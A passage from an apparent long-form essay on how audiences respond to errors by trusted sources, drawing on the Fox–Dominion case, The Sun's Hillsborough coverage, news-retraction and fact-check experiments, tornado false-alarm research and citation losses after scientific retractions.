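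Fox's internal reaction became public because Dominion Voting Systems, a maker of voting machines, sued the network for $1.6 billion over broadcasts accusing the company of rigging the election. Dominion's lawyers published messages in which one employee wrote that viewers were "FURIOUS" and the founder, Rupert Murdoch, told the chief executive that Fox was "getting creamed by CNN". Tucker Carlson, the network's prime-time star, asked his producer whether executives understood how much trust they had lost with the audience, and worried that an alternative like Newsmax could be devastating. A senior executive wrote that Fox was concerned about Newsmax and One America News Network, not its larger rivals CNN and MSNBC (Folkenflik, 2025, *In a brawl over right-wing TV, Newsmax sues Fox News*).

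Bauder (2023), in *Records released in Fox defamation suit show pressures on network's journalists*, describes what followed in the newsroom. Anchor Bret Baier suggested giving Arizona to Trump. Reporter Kristin Fisher said her boss told her to do better at "respecting our audience" after she covered a press conference by Trump's lawyer. After another reporter tweeted that there was no evidence of voting systems changing votes, Carlson demanded her dismissal and the tweet disappeared. Two Washington executives who were key to the Arizona call lost their jobs two months later. However, Fox stood by the call, and for the 2024 election it kept the consultant who ran its decision desk.

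Fox said that it had aired newsworthy charges by the president and his allies, that the First Amendment protected this, and that Dominion had taken quotes out of context. Dominion's lawyers did choose the messages, which makes them a poor guide to how many of the staff agreed. The messages are better evidence of what the executives feared, because several people wrote the same thing to one another in private when they could see the ratings.

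### Whether the viewers had a case

Fox's call was right, but it could have been premature. Biden won Arizona by about 10,500 votes out of 3.4 million, or 0.3 percentage points, and his lead shrank for days as officials counted the remaining ballots. The Associated Press called the state within hours of Fox, but most other networks waited more than a week. A decision desk should call a state only when it is almost certain of the winner. If the evidence that night justified a probability of 90%, Fox was overconfident even though Biden won.

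A viewer who thought Fox had made its call too early would have had a fair complaint but a weak reason to leave. Overconfidence in a claim that deserved 90% confidence and came true is a minor mistake, and a viewer worried about premature calls would have been unlikely to switch to Newsmax, which was airing false allegations of fraud.

Some of Fox's fall in late 2020 was probably due to disappointment at Trump's defeat, since people follow politics less when their side has lost. Bauder (2025) observes in *Fox News thrives two years after court settlement* that Fox's audience is more interested in a Trump administration than it was in Biden's. The prime-time audience of the liberal-leaning MSNBC fell 21% between the spring of 2023 and the spring of 2025, after Trump had returned to office, without anything like Fox's Arizona call to explain the loss. CNN's lead may also have owed something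 to Democrats who wanted to watch their victory.

Disappointment at the election result can't explain why Newsmax's audience grew tenfold, because its viewers' candidate had lost too. The 510,000 viewers it gained are the best available measure of how many people went looking for a different account of the result. They may have been reacting to more than Fox's Arizona call. On 9 November the Fox anchor Neil Cavuto cut away from a press conference when Trump's press secretary began alleging fraud, and Fox reporters were correcting Trump's claims in the same weeks. All of this reporting was accurate, so the conclusion is much the same whichever part of it drove people away.

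### What the court did and what the viewers did

According to Bauder, Fox recovered its lead after Biden took office by moving more sharply to the right. In April 2023 it paid Dominion $787.5 million to settle the case before trial, and shortly afterwards it fired Carlson. Fox could deduct the payment from its taxable income, and insurance may have covered part of it.

Fox's viewers do not seem to have minded the falsehoods that led to the Dominion case. In the second quarter of 2025 Fox averaged 2.63 million viewers in weekday prime time, 56% more than in the same quarter of 2023. Viewing in that earlier quarter was unusually low because many of Carlson's fans had just left. If his departure had cut the audience by a fifth (an invented figure), the increase from the normal level would have been about 25%, which would still be unusual when households are cancelling cable. Tim Graham of the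 Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, thought that Fox's audience saw the case as an attack by the left.

Dominion could claim damages because the false story had harmed its business. Fox's viewers, who had been told the false story, had no such claim and showed little sign of wanting one. The settlement penalized Fox for inaccuracy, but the penalty came from a company Fox had accused, not from the people who relied on Fox for news. In 2020 those viewers had penalized Fox for an accurate report.

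The same two pressures acted on Newsmax. In December 2020 it told viewers that nobody had offered evidence of Dominion manipulating votes, and the following April it apologised for false allegations about a Dominion employee, who then dropped it from his lawsuit. By August 2025 it had sold shares to the public and was inviting its viewers to invest. It settled with Dominion for $67 million that month but stood by its coverage. Graham's explanation was that a channel that pays attention to its audience doesn't want to look as though it is "knuckling under".

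### The same reasoning in both audiences

The example of a source that is either always right or no better than a coin flip can describe both audiences. Suppose a reader in Liverpool was 90% sure that The Sun was reliable and, having talked to people who had been at Hillsborough, 99% sure that the fans had not robbed the dead. The front page saying they had should have cut her trust in the paper from 90% to 15%. A reader elsewhere who knew no witnesses might have thought the story 70% likely, after years of newspaper stories about football hooligans. If he began with the same trust in the paper, it should have risen slightly, to 93%. The same false article could ruin the paper's reputation in one city and do it no harm elsewhere, even if everybody reasoned well.

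Suppose a Fox viewer had 90% trust in the network and was 90% sure that Trump had won Arizona. When Fox called the state for Biden, her trust in Fox should have fallen to 64%, and she should have become 68% sure that Biden had won. To go on believing that Trump had probably won, she would have needed to be more than 95% sure beforehand. With only 50% trust in Fox, being more than 75% sure would have been enough. Viewers who left unpersuaded may therefore have trusted Fox less than their loyalty suggested, been extremely sure of the result, or not been watching mainly to find out who won.

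The two situations must have felt much alike to the audiences, because each outlet contradicted something its audience thought it knew. Liverpool's readers knew what had happened from witnesses, whereas Fox's viewers believed what they did because of the candidate they supported and the people around them, and the vote count proved them wrong. Nobody could have worked out from the sales figures and ratings alone which outlet had told the truth.

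Later evidence should have distinguished the cases. Once Biden's win in Arizona was certain, the viewer in the example should have trusted Fox at 95%, more than before the call. Viewers who want only the truth, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, should then come back. Fox's viewers did come back, but only after the network had changed its coverage to suit them, so their return is weak evidence of whether they had forgiven the call. Viewers who thought the election was stolen never got an outcome they accepted, because they distrusted the officials who counted the votes. The truth-seeking model could therefore still be right, but many viewers' anger at hearing Trump corrected fits better with people who wanted to hear that they were right.

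Fox could win back its audience by changing its programmes, which it began doing within days, but The Sun could only admit that an old story was wrong. Its assistant editor said that people in Liverpool would never accept an apology unless the paper named its source. When the official inquiry cleared the fans in 2012 and the paper apologised on its front page, readers elsewhere also learned that it had misled them. But by then the story was 23 years old and the editor who ran it had long since left, so those readers could reasonably trust the current paper about as much as before. In 2021, nine out of ten newsagents in Lancashire were still selling it.

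## News corrections, fact-checks and reliability labels

People in Liverpool knew from witnesses that The Sun was wrong, but most readers learn of an error only if the outlet itself, a fact-checker, a rating service or, less often, somebody else points it out. Experimenters can vary who points out the error and what they say, which separates the reaction to the error from everything else that affects sales and ratings.

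### What a retraction costs the outlet

Freitag, Gochee and colleagues (2023) based their experiment in *The Corrections Dilemma* on stories that *The New York Times* and the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) ran and later retracted, about a Canadian who said he had been an executioner for ISIS. They showed 2,862 people in the United States a simulated Twitter feed in which a CBC tweet presented the man's claim as fact. Participants rated the claim and the CBC, saw a second feed, and rated both again.

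Chance decided what the second feed contained. Some people saw a tweet in which the CBC admitted that its reporting fell short of its standards. Others saw an outsider ask why news organisations had published such an unreliable source. Two further groups saw both tweets, in opposite orders, and a control group saw neither. The table gives the differences from the control group, on four-point scales:

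| Second feed | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outsider's question | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Retraction, then question | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Question, then retraction | +0.57 | −0.14 |

In the control group, 63% thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate, compared with 53% after the outsider's question and 19% after the retraction. The comparison favors the retraction because the CBC admitted a failure, while the outsider only raised a doubt. Freitag and colleagues chose the outsider's wording because critics on social media can rarely prove that a story is false.

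Trust fell by less than 4% of the scale's range. The audience may not have been too lenient. In the earlier newspaper example, one error lowered the chance that the next statement would be true only from 90% to 80%, and here a liar had deceived the CBC. Trust fell most among people who generally trusted the media most, perhaps because the others had little trust to lose.

### Why an outlet might say nothing

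An outlet that publishes a false story loses less trust by staying silent than by retracting it, whether or not anyone challenges the story. If nobody does, trust doesn't fall when the outlet stays silent, but it falls by 0.11 when the outlet retracts. If an outsider challenges the story, trust falls by 0.06 if the outlet stays silent and by 0.14 if it retracts. Retracting before the challenge rather than after it makes no measurable difference to trust.

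An outlet that would have to retract once challenged can lose 0.11 by retracting now or risk losing 0.14 later, so on average it loses less by staying silent unless the chance of a challenge is above about 80%. These differences are small, with wide margins of error, and a critic who has proof might do more damage than one who only asks a question. But the results give an outlet no reason to retract early, and its silence leaves many more readers believing the story.

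A rational audience would not create this incentive if it knew that good outlets retract errors more readily than poor ones. Suppose good newspapers retract 60% of their errors and poor ones 20% (invented figures). A reader is 80% sure that her newspaper is good, and learning of an error would lower that to 40% if she didn't know whether the newspaper had retracted it. Her confidence should fall only to 67% if the newspaper retracts the error, but to 25% if she hears of it from somebody else and the newspaper never retracts it.

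Freitag and colleagues cite surveys in which people said they valued outlets that admit mistakes. But in a Swedish experiment, adding a correction to a story about the cost of a water park did not increase readers' trust in the story.

Readers who judge newspapers by how many corrections they print can rank a good newspaper below a poor one. For example, a good newspaper might make 50 errors in 1,000 reports and a poor one 300. If the good one corrects 30 of its errors and the poor one corrects 15, the good one prints twice as many corrections and looks less accurate.

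### Why people keep believing a withdrawn story

Nearly one in five people who saw the CBC's retraction still thought the claim was at least somewhat accurate. Some may not have read the tweet or may have doubted it. But Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis found in *Retractions* that people also react too little to retractions when they have no outlet to distrust and no side to take.

In one experiment, a box held five balls. Four were "noise" balls, two yellow and two blue. The fifth, the "truth" ball, was equally likely to be yellow or blue. Participants estimated the chance that it was yellow, and earned more, on average, for accurate estimates. They saw the colour of each ball drawn, but not whether it was noise or truth, and each ball went back before the next draw. A yellow ball comes up 60% of the time if the truth ball is yellow and 40% if it is blue, so one yellow draw should raise the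 estimate from 50% to 60%. A blue draw should then bring it back to 50%.

Sometimes participants then learned that the blue ball had been noise. This cancels the blue draw, so the estimate should return to 60%, as it would after another yellow draw. But people's estimates moved only about half as far after a retraction as after an equivalent new draw.

Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to process than new draws. A yellow ball is direct evidence for an answer, but a person who learns that an earlier ball was noise has to work out what that ball had suggested and then undo it. Participants took longer and made larger errors with retractions, though they did better when the retraction concerned the most recent draw.

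With news, failures of memory and political motives add to this difficulty, and people may keep using a story they know is false. *Does truth matter to voters?* (Aird, Ecker and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment with a fictitious report of a robbery. The report first said that police suspected Aboriginal Australians and later withdrew this. When asked why the shop owner had trouble understanding the robbers, some participants mentioned an Aboriginal language, though most could recall the correction. Readers who still half believe a story have less reason to blame the outlet that published it, so weak retractions protect poor sources as well as leaving the public misinformed.

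### When the corrector pays for somebody else's error

Journalists can lose trust for pointing out other people's mistakes, as well as for making their own, as the CBC did. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023) reports two experiments in Chile with a total of 1,472 participants. Fact-checks reduced false beliefs by similar amounts whatever their format. But people who had read political fact-checks trusted the news less than control groups did and thought the media more biased, especially when the fact-check debunked a claim that suited their own side.

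People can believe a correction and think less of whoever made it without contradicting themselves. In the example of the perfect source and the coin-flipper, an unexpected report moved the audience's beliefs towards what it said but still lowered their trust in the source.

Surprise does not fully explain why people distrust journalists who correct claims. *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* (Dolan, 2024) describes two experiments by Randy Stein and Caroline Meyersohn, each with 691 people. Participants rated how likely some claims were to be true, then read a journalist's report that confirmed or corrected one of them. The claims were political or economic in one experiment and about products in the other. Participants distrusted journalists who corrected claims more than those who confirmed them, even when they had already suspected that the claim was false.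 A reader who cares only about accuracy should think better of a journalist who agrees with her suspicion.

Participants also wanted more evidence for corrections and suspected the journalists who made them of exploiting the situation. Both liberals and conservatives reacted this way, although trust in the journalists was fairly high overall. Here too the audience punished the wrong party, as when people blame a news outlet for an AI system's mistake.

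Corrections can work despite this distrust. *Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2024) summarises 21 experiments with over 14,000 people. Cameron Martel and David Rand put fact-checkers' warnings on most of the false posts that some participants saw, and the warnings worked even on people who distrusted fact-checkers.

It is also unclear whether fact-checks reduce trust in daily life. For *Does fact-checking influence media trust?*, Wouters, Wittner Franckx and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in Flanders three times in the six months before the 2024 elections. Those who came across more fact-checks tended to trust the media more. This does not show that fact-checks build trust, because people who trust the media probably also read more of them. But if each fact-check did lasting damage, regular readers would probably be less trusting than that.

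### What readers do when they learn of an error

Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2020), in *Do People Value More Informative News?*, tested whether a false report makes people less willing to read the outlet that published it. They told 2,081 Americans that the CIA had recently extracted a spy from Russia, and that some outlets had falsely reported that the CIA acted because it feared President Trump would mishandle secrets. They then told a random group that CNN was one of these outlets, and offered everyone free access to a CNN article about the Trump impeachment inquiry.

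People who knew of CNN's error thought its articles were worse and more biased. They also trusted CNN slightly less, by about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). They were no less willing to read the article, with an estimated increase of 0.8 percentage points (standard error 1.8).

Chopra and colleagues concluded that people read news for reasons besides information. The result would also be expected if participants cared about accuracy but learned little. The information they received raised the perceived chance that a CNN article about Trump contained a false claim by only 2.8 points, which is little reason to refuse a free article. The experiment also could not have ruled out a fall in demand of that size.

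Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2021), in *Do People Demand Fact-Checked News?*, offered people a weekly newsletter with the three top MSNBC stories about President Biden's economic relief plan. Among Biden voters, 49.7% of the control group signed up. The rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when the offer included a promise to fact-check the stories and flag any errors, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

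That average combines two opposite effects. The promise of fact-checking raised sign-ups by 4.5 points among Democrats with moderate views and lowered them by 6.2 points among those with strong views. A reader who wants only the truth has no reason to avoid a free fact-check, because she can ignore it. Distrust of the fact-checkers is unlikely to explain the drop, since 95% of respondents had at least some trust in them. When the stories came from Fox News, fact-checking raised sign-ups by 10 points, so people were more interested in exposing errors in an outlet they disliked.

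Respondents also thought that 72% of the Fox stories and 30% of the MSNBC stories would contain a factual error. The economists found errors in 11% and 9.5%, respectively. They may have missed some, but that would hardly explain why respondents expected so many more errors from Fox when the two outlets had similar results. Many people seem to assume that an opposing outlet makes errors without having noticed any, so one more documented error gives them little reason to change what they read.

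In the newsletter study, people who trusted the newsletter more were much more likely to sign up for it. But fact-checking made the newsletter seem more accurate and hardly changed the number of readers. A survey of trust can therefore show who is likely to read an outlet now without reliably predicting whether a scandal will shrink its audience.

Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024), in *The Demand for News*, a paper that replaces the 2020 one, tested a stronger signal. Respondents saw two main findings of an official report, one awkward for each party. They then learned that *The Boston Herald* had reported both findings, or only one. Leaving out a finding made both Biden and Trump voters think the newspaper less accurate, by half to three quarters of a standard deviation when the slant was left-wing. The table shows how the slant changed the share who signed up for a newsletter of the paper's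 articles, which was 18–19% without a slant:

| | Slant towards their own side | Slant towards the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Trump voters | +0.5 points | −5.2 points |
| Biden voters | −2.6 points | −8.6 points |

Neither change in the left-hand column is statistically distinguishable from zero. The changes in the right-hand column are losses of a quarter and nearly half of the subscribers. Readers do punish an outlet they consider less accurate, but much more reliably when its failing hurts their own side. Using a statistical model of these choices, Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and having one's beliefs confirmed matter about equally to readers. The *Herald* left out facts rather than stating false ones, and readers may judge an outright falsehood differently.

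### Labels that follow people around the web

Each of these experiments drew people's attention to a single outlet, whereas the rating service NewsGuard covers thousands. Its journalists score news sites from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, and its browser extension summarises each site's record with a shield beside its links, green for a score of at least 60 and red for anything lower. One criterion is whether a site regularly corrects its errors, so outlets also get some credit for the retractions that reduce trust in them elsewhere.

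In *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* (2022), Aslett, Guess and colleagues gave a random group of Americans an incentive to install the extension in early summer 2020. They surveyed 3,337 people and had browsing records for 968 of them. After three to four weeks, the labels made no detectable difference to how much unreliable news people read, their trust in the media, or their belief in false stories about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The experiment was large enough to detect quite small effects.

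However, the participants had few unreliable sources to abandon. More than 65% of those with browsing records had not visited any unreliable sites in the weeks before, and the average score of the news they read was 87.6. Many may also have seen few shield labels, since the typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages.

Among the tenth of participants with the worst news diets, the average score rose by 5.4% while the labels were on and by 8.6% in the two weeks after the free service ended and the shields stopped showing ratings. People may have learned which sites to avoid. But this subgroup had fewer than 100 of the 968 participants, split between the two groups, and Aslett and colleagues looked for the effect only after their planned tests had found nothing. The result is therefore only a hint that labels help the people who most need them.

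### Politicians whose claims fail a fact-check

Voters can likewise accept that a politician was wrong without withdrawing their support. For *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues asked 1,776 Americans in November 2015 how far they believed eight statements Donald Trump had made while campaigning. Four were true and four were false, including the claim that vaccines cause autism. The researchers then explained which were true and asked again. Trump's supporters lowered their belief in the false statements but did not change their voting preferences. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Brendan Nyhan and three colleagues similarly found that fact-checks corrected beliefs about Trump's claims but barely affected opinions of him.

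In a University of Western Australia statement, Briony Swire-Thompson, who led the 2017 study, took the result to suggest that spreading misinformation had not hindered Trump's candidacy. Eight statements, half of them true, are weak support for that conclusion. Suppose people think that 60% of an honest politician's contested statements are true and 40% of a dishonest one's. Four true statements and four false ones are then no evidence either way about the politician's honesty, and should not change the mind of a voter who cares about it. Four false statements and one true one should lower an undecided person's estimate of the chance that the politician is honest from 50% to 23%.

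Aird and colleagues tested this by varying the mix of true and false statements. They showed 370 Australians statements by Bill Shorten or Malcolm Turnbull, then the leaders of the Labor and Liberal parties. Participants' support did not change when they saw four false statements and four true ones. When they saw four false and one true, it fell by similar amounts on the left and the right. Some of Trump's supporters might therefore have become less supportive if they had seen more false statements and fewer true ones. But voters did not much like either Australian leader, which makes it easier to withdraw support.

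### How long a loss of trust lasts

Freitag and colleagues measured trust in the CBC within minutes of the retraction, so they do not know whether people still trusted it less later or read it less. By the earlier calculation, about six correct reports should make up for one error, so a regular reader might forgive a single retraction within days.

*A Downward Spiral?* followed the same Chileans over time to test whether misinformation and distrust of the media feed each other. People who believed dubious claims at the start trusted the news slightly less later, and those who trusted it less held slightly more false beliefs afterwards. But these links were weak, and trusting the media did not protect people against false claims, so the study found no sign of a spiral.

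The boycott of The Sun in Liverpool lasted for decades, but campaigners, shopkeepers and neighbours there reminded people of the story. Somebody who reads a retraction alone on a phone doesn't get those reminders.

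## Tornado warnings and false alarms

People in tornado-prone areas learn from experience how accurate their forecasters are. The National Weather Service (NWS), the US government's forecaster, issues each tornado warning for a specific area and period, and by the end of that period a tornado has either touched down there or not. Because the warnings are free, residents can punish the NWS for a bad record only by ignoring them, which can be fatal.

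Residents can still miss the NWS's errors. As Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) point out in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, people get no official message afterwards that a warning was false, and the NWS does not actively publicise its yearly record. A family that sat in the basement for half an hour and heard only rain may never learn whether a tornado touched down in a field ten miles away.

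### False alarms and missed tornadoes

A warning followed by a tornado is a hit, a warning without one is a false alarm, and a tornado without a warning is a miss. The false-alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out to be false:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms / (hits + false alarms)

Trainor and colleagues put the share of American tornado warnings that were false alarms at 74% over five years. Forecasters also count the share of tornadoes they warned of, which *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) puts at about seven in ten.

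A forecaster can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. Suppose an office watches 320 storms in a year (all the figures are invented). Twenty look dangerous, and half of them produce a tornado. Fifty look doubtful, and one in five does. The other 250 look mild, and one in 25 does. Each group therefore produces ten tornadoes, and the office has to decide which storms to warn about:

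| Storms the office warns about | Warnings | False alarms | False-alarm ratio | Tornadoes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20 of 30 |
| Dangerous and doubtful | 70 | 50 | 71% | 10 of 30 |
| All | 320 | 290 | 91% | None |

The forecaster is equally skilled in all three rows. Only better knowledge, for example from better radar, would reduce both errors. The real NWS is close to the second row, and after 2012 it moved towards the first. Its false-alarm ratio fell, but it also warned of a smaller share of tornadoes and gave shorter notice. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* attributes this to "a higher threshold for warning" rather than a change in skill.

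Even a good forecast office raises many false alarms, so one more is weak evidence about its quality. If 70% of warnings from good offices and 85% of warnings from poor ones are false alarms, a resident who is 80% sure that her office is good should be 77% sure after a false alarm and 89% sure after a hit. But she should take a warning less seriously wherever false alarms are more common, because a tornado is less likely to follow it. People who respond less in such places may be using the warnings sensibly, without having lost trust in the forecasters.

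### Deaths where false alarms are common

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Simmons and Sutter used a regression on American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to compare casualties in places with different recent false-alarm ratios, allowing for the strength of the tornado and how much notice people had. Tornadoes killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more where the ratio was one standard deviation higher.

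These effects are large, but the evidence is indirect because Simmons and Sutter did not observe who took shelter. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make tornadoes deadlier, and a regression can control only for measured differences. However, a similar pattern appeared in Japan's 2018 floods, where municipalities with more frequent false alarms tended to have more casualties and greater economic losses.

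### Three surveys that disagree

Surveys can measure what people think of warnings and what they do when one arrives, the steps between the forecaster's record and the casualties. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) matched a large regional survey to the NWS's archive of warnings and tornadoes. People's impressions of accuracy partly reflected the actual record. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the NWS less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take protective action in response to a hypothetical warning. This is the sequence forecasters fear, but the survey measured intended rather than actual responses.

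Between 2008 and 2010, Trainor and colleagues telephoned 804 people within weeks of 17 severe storms, most of which had produced tornadoes, and asked what they had done. For every ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that a resident had taken any protective action were 18% lower, and the odds of sheltering rather than doing nothing were 39% lower. But residents did not seem to know the ratio. When asked to rate the frequency of false alarms in their area from 1 to 10, 65% answered 1 or 2, although the true ratio was above 50% in most areas. Their answers did not predict whether they had acted.

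Trust in local weather providers was slightly lower where the false alarm ratio was higher (a correlation of −0.12), but people who reported more trust were not noticeably more likely to shelter.

Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in 2016 and found no evidence that false alarms made people less likely to act on warnings. On average, respondents estimated that 39% of warnings were false alarms, while the actual figure in their counties was about 87%. The estimated and actual ratios were almost uncorrelated. The actual ratio did not predict whether people said they had acted on a past alert, and people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to say they had.

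| | Do impressions follow the record? | Do people act less where the actual ratio is higher? | Do people act less if they think the ratio is higher? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ripberger and colleagues | Partly | Only indirectly, through trust | Yes, by their own prediction |
| Trainor and colleagues | Hardly | Yes | No |
| Lim and colleagues | No | No | No, slightly more |

Sampling error does not explain the disagreement in the middle column, because Lim and colleagues' estimates, taken at face value, are precise enough to rule out an effect as large as the one Trainor and colleagues found. Each survey has a weakness that could explain the disagreement. Trainor and colleagues had only 17 counties, so any other difference between the counties with high ratios and the rest could have produced their result. Only 11% of the households they sampled took part. Lim and colleagues covered far more places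 but relied on people's memories of an alert that could have been years old.

The measure of each county's record was also noisy, because the average county had only about 13 warnings in five years. If every warning had a 13% chance of being right, a county with 12 warnings would have no hits about 19% of the time by chance. Around 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Much of the difference between counties is therefore chance, which would hide a modest effect on behaviour.

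A resident would need about 50 warnings, or nearly 20 years' worth, to tell with ten-to-one odds whether local warnings are right 25% or 13% of the time. So it is unsurprising that people's impressions don't vary with their county's record. But luck can't explain why people guess that 39% of warnings are false alarms when the actual figure is 87%. If the figure were 39%, the average county would have had about eight correct warnings in five years, but it had fewer than two.

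People may mean different things by "false alarm". When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen, and 35% described a warning with no good reason behind it. One respondent in the second group said, "they lied to us". Another 7% thought of a malfunction or a siren test. A person who counts only unjustified warnings will report few false alarms, regardless of the NWS's figures. *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings* (Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) found similar leniency in Kyushu, Japan, where most of 997 respondents counted a flood warning as a hit if the river reached a hazardous level, even without an overflow.

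Relief probably helps too, whereas a false newspaper story gives its readers nothing to be relieved or grateful about. Lim and colleagues' respondents reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger. About 58% said a false alarm made them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, though 38% said they would second-guess it.

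People who perceive more false alarms are, unexpectedly, more likely to take shelter. This may simply be because people who go down to the basement every time have more wasted trips to remember. Ratings of accuracy show the expected pattern. People who rated tornado alerts ten points more accurate, out of 100, had about 17% higher odds of having acted. But acting may have shaped the rating, since people who have sheltered have a reason to think the alert was worth heeding.

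### Salting roads in the laboratory

In an experiment, participants can see every error and be randomly assigned to more or less accurate advisers. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, had students manage a road maintenance company through 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night, and leaving them unsalted when the temperature fell below freezing cost $5,000, so salting was cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer aid advised whether to salt and also gave some students the probability of freezing.

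The experimenters varied the probability at which the aid began to recommend salt. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, the dissertation that first reported the experiment, gives the results for 354 students. A compliance score of 1.00 means that students agreed with the advice no more often than others who never saw it, and 1.20 means 20% more often:

| Aid recommends salt from | False-alarm ratio | Freezes missed, of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and probability |
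|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The best possible adviser, in the second row, was wrong in nearly two thirds of its recommendations to salt. The more cautious adviser in the third row gave fewer false alarms but did not increase compliance. Raising the share of false alarms from 64% to 68% reduced compliance. LeClerc and Joslyn considered this the first evidence from a controlled experiment that false alarms weaken the response to weather warnings, and judged the effect moderate, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015).

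Some of that loss was good judgment. The aid in the first row recommended salt on nights when salting wasted money, and students who ignored it on those nights did better than those who obeyed. This would also explain why stating the probability did not reduce the loss, since a student who could see that the chance of freezing was 12% had a reason to refuse the advice. Compliance fell from 1.20 to 1.06 among students who saw the probability and from 1.11 to 1.05 among those who did not.

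Stating the probability helped more when the advice was good. With the aid in the second row, students who also saw the probability followed the advice more often, and their decisions cost an expected $991 a night, compared with $1,050 for students who saw only the advice and $920 for perfect decisions. Students who saw the probability also rated their trust higher, at 2.83 versus 2.42 on a six-point scale, though that difference could be due to chance.

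In an earlier version of the game, students followed the advice for an average of only three nights. Nearly 60% of the recommendations to salt were false alarms, and explaining how the aid worked made no difference. In another condition, trust did not recover when forecasts improved after a poor start, but it stayed higher throughout when forecasts stated a probability. LeClerc recommends adding probabilities to warnings, which also means forecasters don't have to miss more storms to look more reliable.

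People respond differently to missed events than to false alarms. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, ran an online experiment in which people could pay for protection over ten seasons. Frequent false alarms led them to buy less protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Frequent misses led them to buy more, whatever the forecast, because they no longer trusted forecasts of a safe season. In both cases people discounted the kind of forecast that had often been wrong, as a Bayesian would.

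### How much the errors cost the forecaster

To compare the field results roughly, suppose that 60% of people ordinarily act on a tornado warning (an invented figure). By Trainor and colleagues' estimate, a false-alarm ratio ten points higher would reduce that to about 55%. If nearly everyone who dies in a tornado had failed to act, the extra deaths Simmons and Sutter estimated would mean that raising the ratio by one standard deviation reduces the share who act to between 48% and 55%. One standard deviation may not equal ten points, however. Lim and colleagues' surveys suggest no reduction.

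False alarms therefore reduce people's reliance on warnings by between nothing and about a fifth. An increase in the false alarm ratio from 75% to 85% would cut the chance that a warning comes true by two fifths, so reliance falls by a smaller proportion than accuracy does. That seems right, since sheltering takes only a few minutes and staying upstairs can be fatal.

People seem to respond more to their impression of accuracy than to the measured record, and outside the laboratory that impression is only weakly related to the record. If the measured false alarm ratio affects behaviour, as Trainor and colleagues and the casualty figures suggest, it must do so in a way that survey questions about false alarms don't capture. For example, residents may copy neighbours who have stopped going to the basement. Even the impression may matter little. In *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio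 on flood protective actions*, Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025) surveyed 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, about a heavy rain warning in 2023. Believing false alarms to be common had no significant effect on whether people protected themselves, though a survey this small could have missed a modest effect.

When people do see the outcomes, they learn from them. *Weathering Climate Change* (Surendra, Cole and Harigaya, 2025) found that farmers in an experiment revised their beliefs about the accuracy of forecasts after false alarms. The small town of Carnation, Washington, is an unusually clear case. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, a siren there sounded a warning in July 2020 that the dam upstream had failed, and residents fled into a traffic jam. A crew working on the system had set it off by mistake, and seven more false alarms followed within four years. Everybody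 heard them and knew that the dam was still standing, and none of the siren's alarms had ever been real. The mayor has since driven to the evacuation site when the alarm sounded and found that nobody else came.

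## Scientists and health authorities

Scientists and health officials have two audiences. Other researchers in the field read the papers, build on them and can repeat the work. The public hears the conclusions on the news and seldom learns how often they hold up. Both audiences judge the same kind of expert, so any difference in how they punish errors probably comes from what each can learn about the errors and do in response.

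### What a retraction costs a researcher

A journal can retract a paper it finds unreliable by publishing a notice that withdraws it. Researchers cite the work they use, so citations measure reliance rather than stated trust. A fall in citations to the retracted paper is weak evidence of lost trust in its author, because nobody should build on a withdrawn result. Citations to the author's earlier papers are better evidence. Those papers have not changed, so if other researchers start citing them less, they probably think less of the author.

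*The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) measured how a retraction affected citations of the authors' earlier papers. It covered 667 retracted papers whose 1,737 authors had no other retraction and had written 45,039 earlier papers. Each earlier paper was compared with two others from the same field and year, one with slightly more citations before the retraction and one with slightly fewer. The later citations of that pair showed roughly how many the author's paper would have received without the retraction.

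When authors had not themselves reported the error that led to a retraction, their earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their yearly citations. The loss grew from 4.7% in the first two years to 12.5% from the fifth year on, whereas lenders' doubts about credit ratings began to fade after a few years. Each earlier paper lost few citations, but the average author had about 26 such papers, which together lost 2.36 citations a year, nearly as many as the retracted paper itself (2.88).

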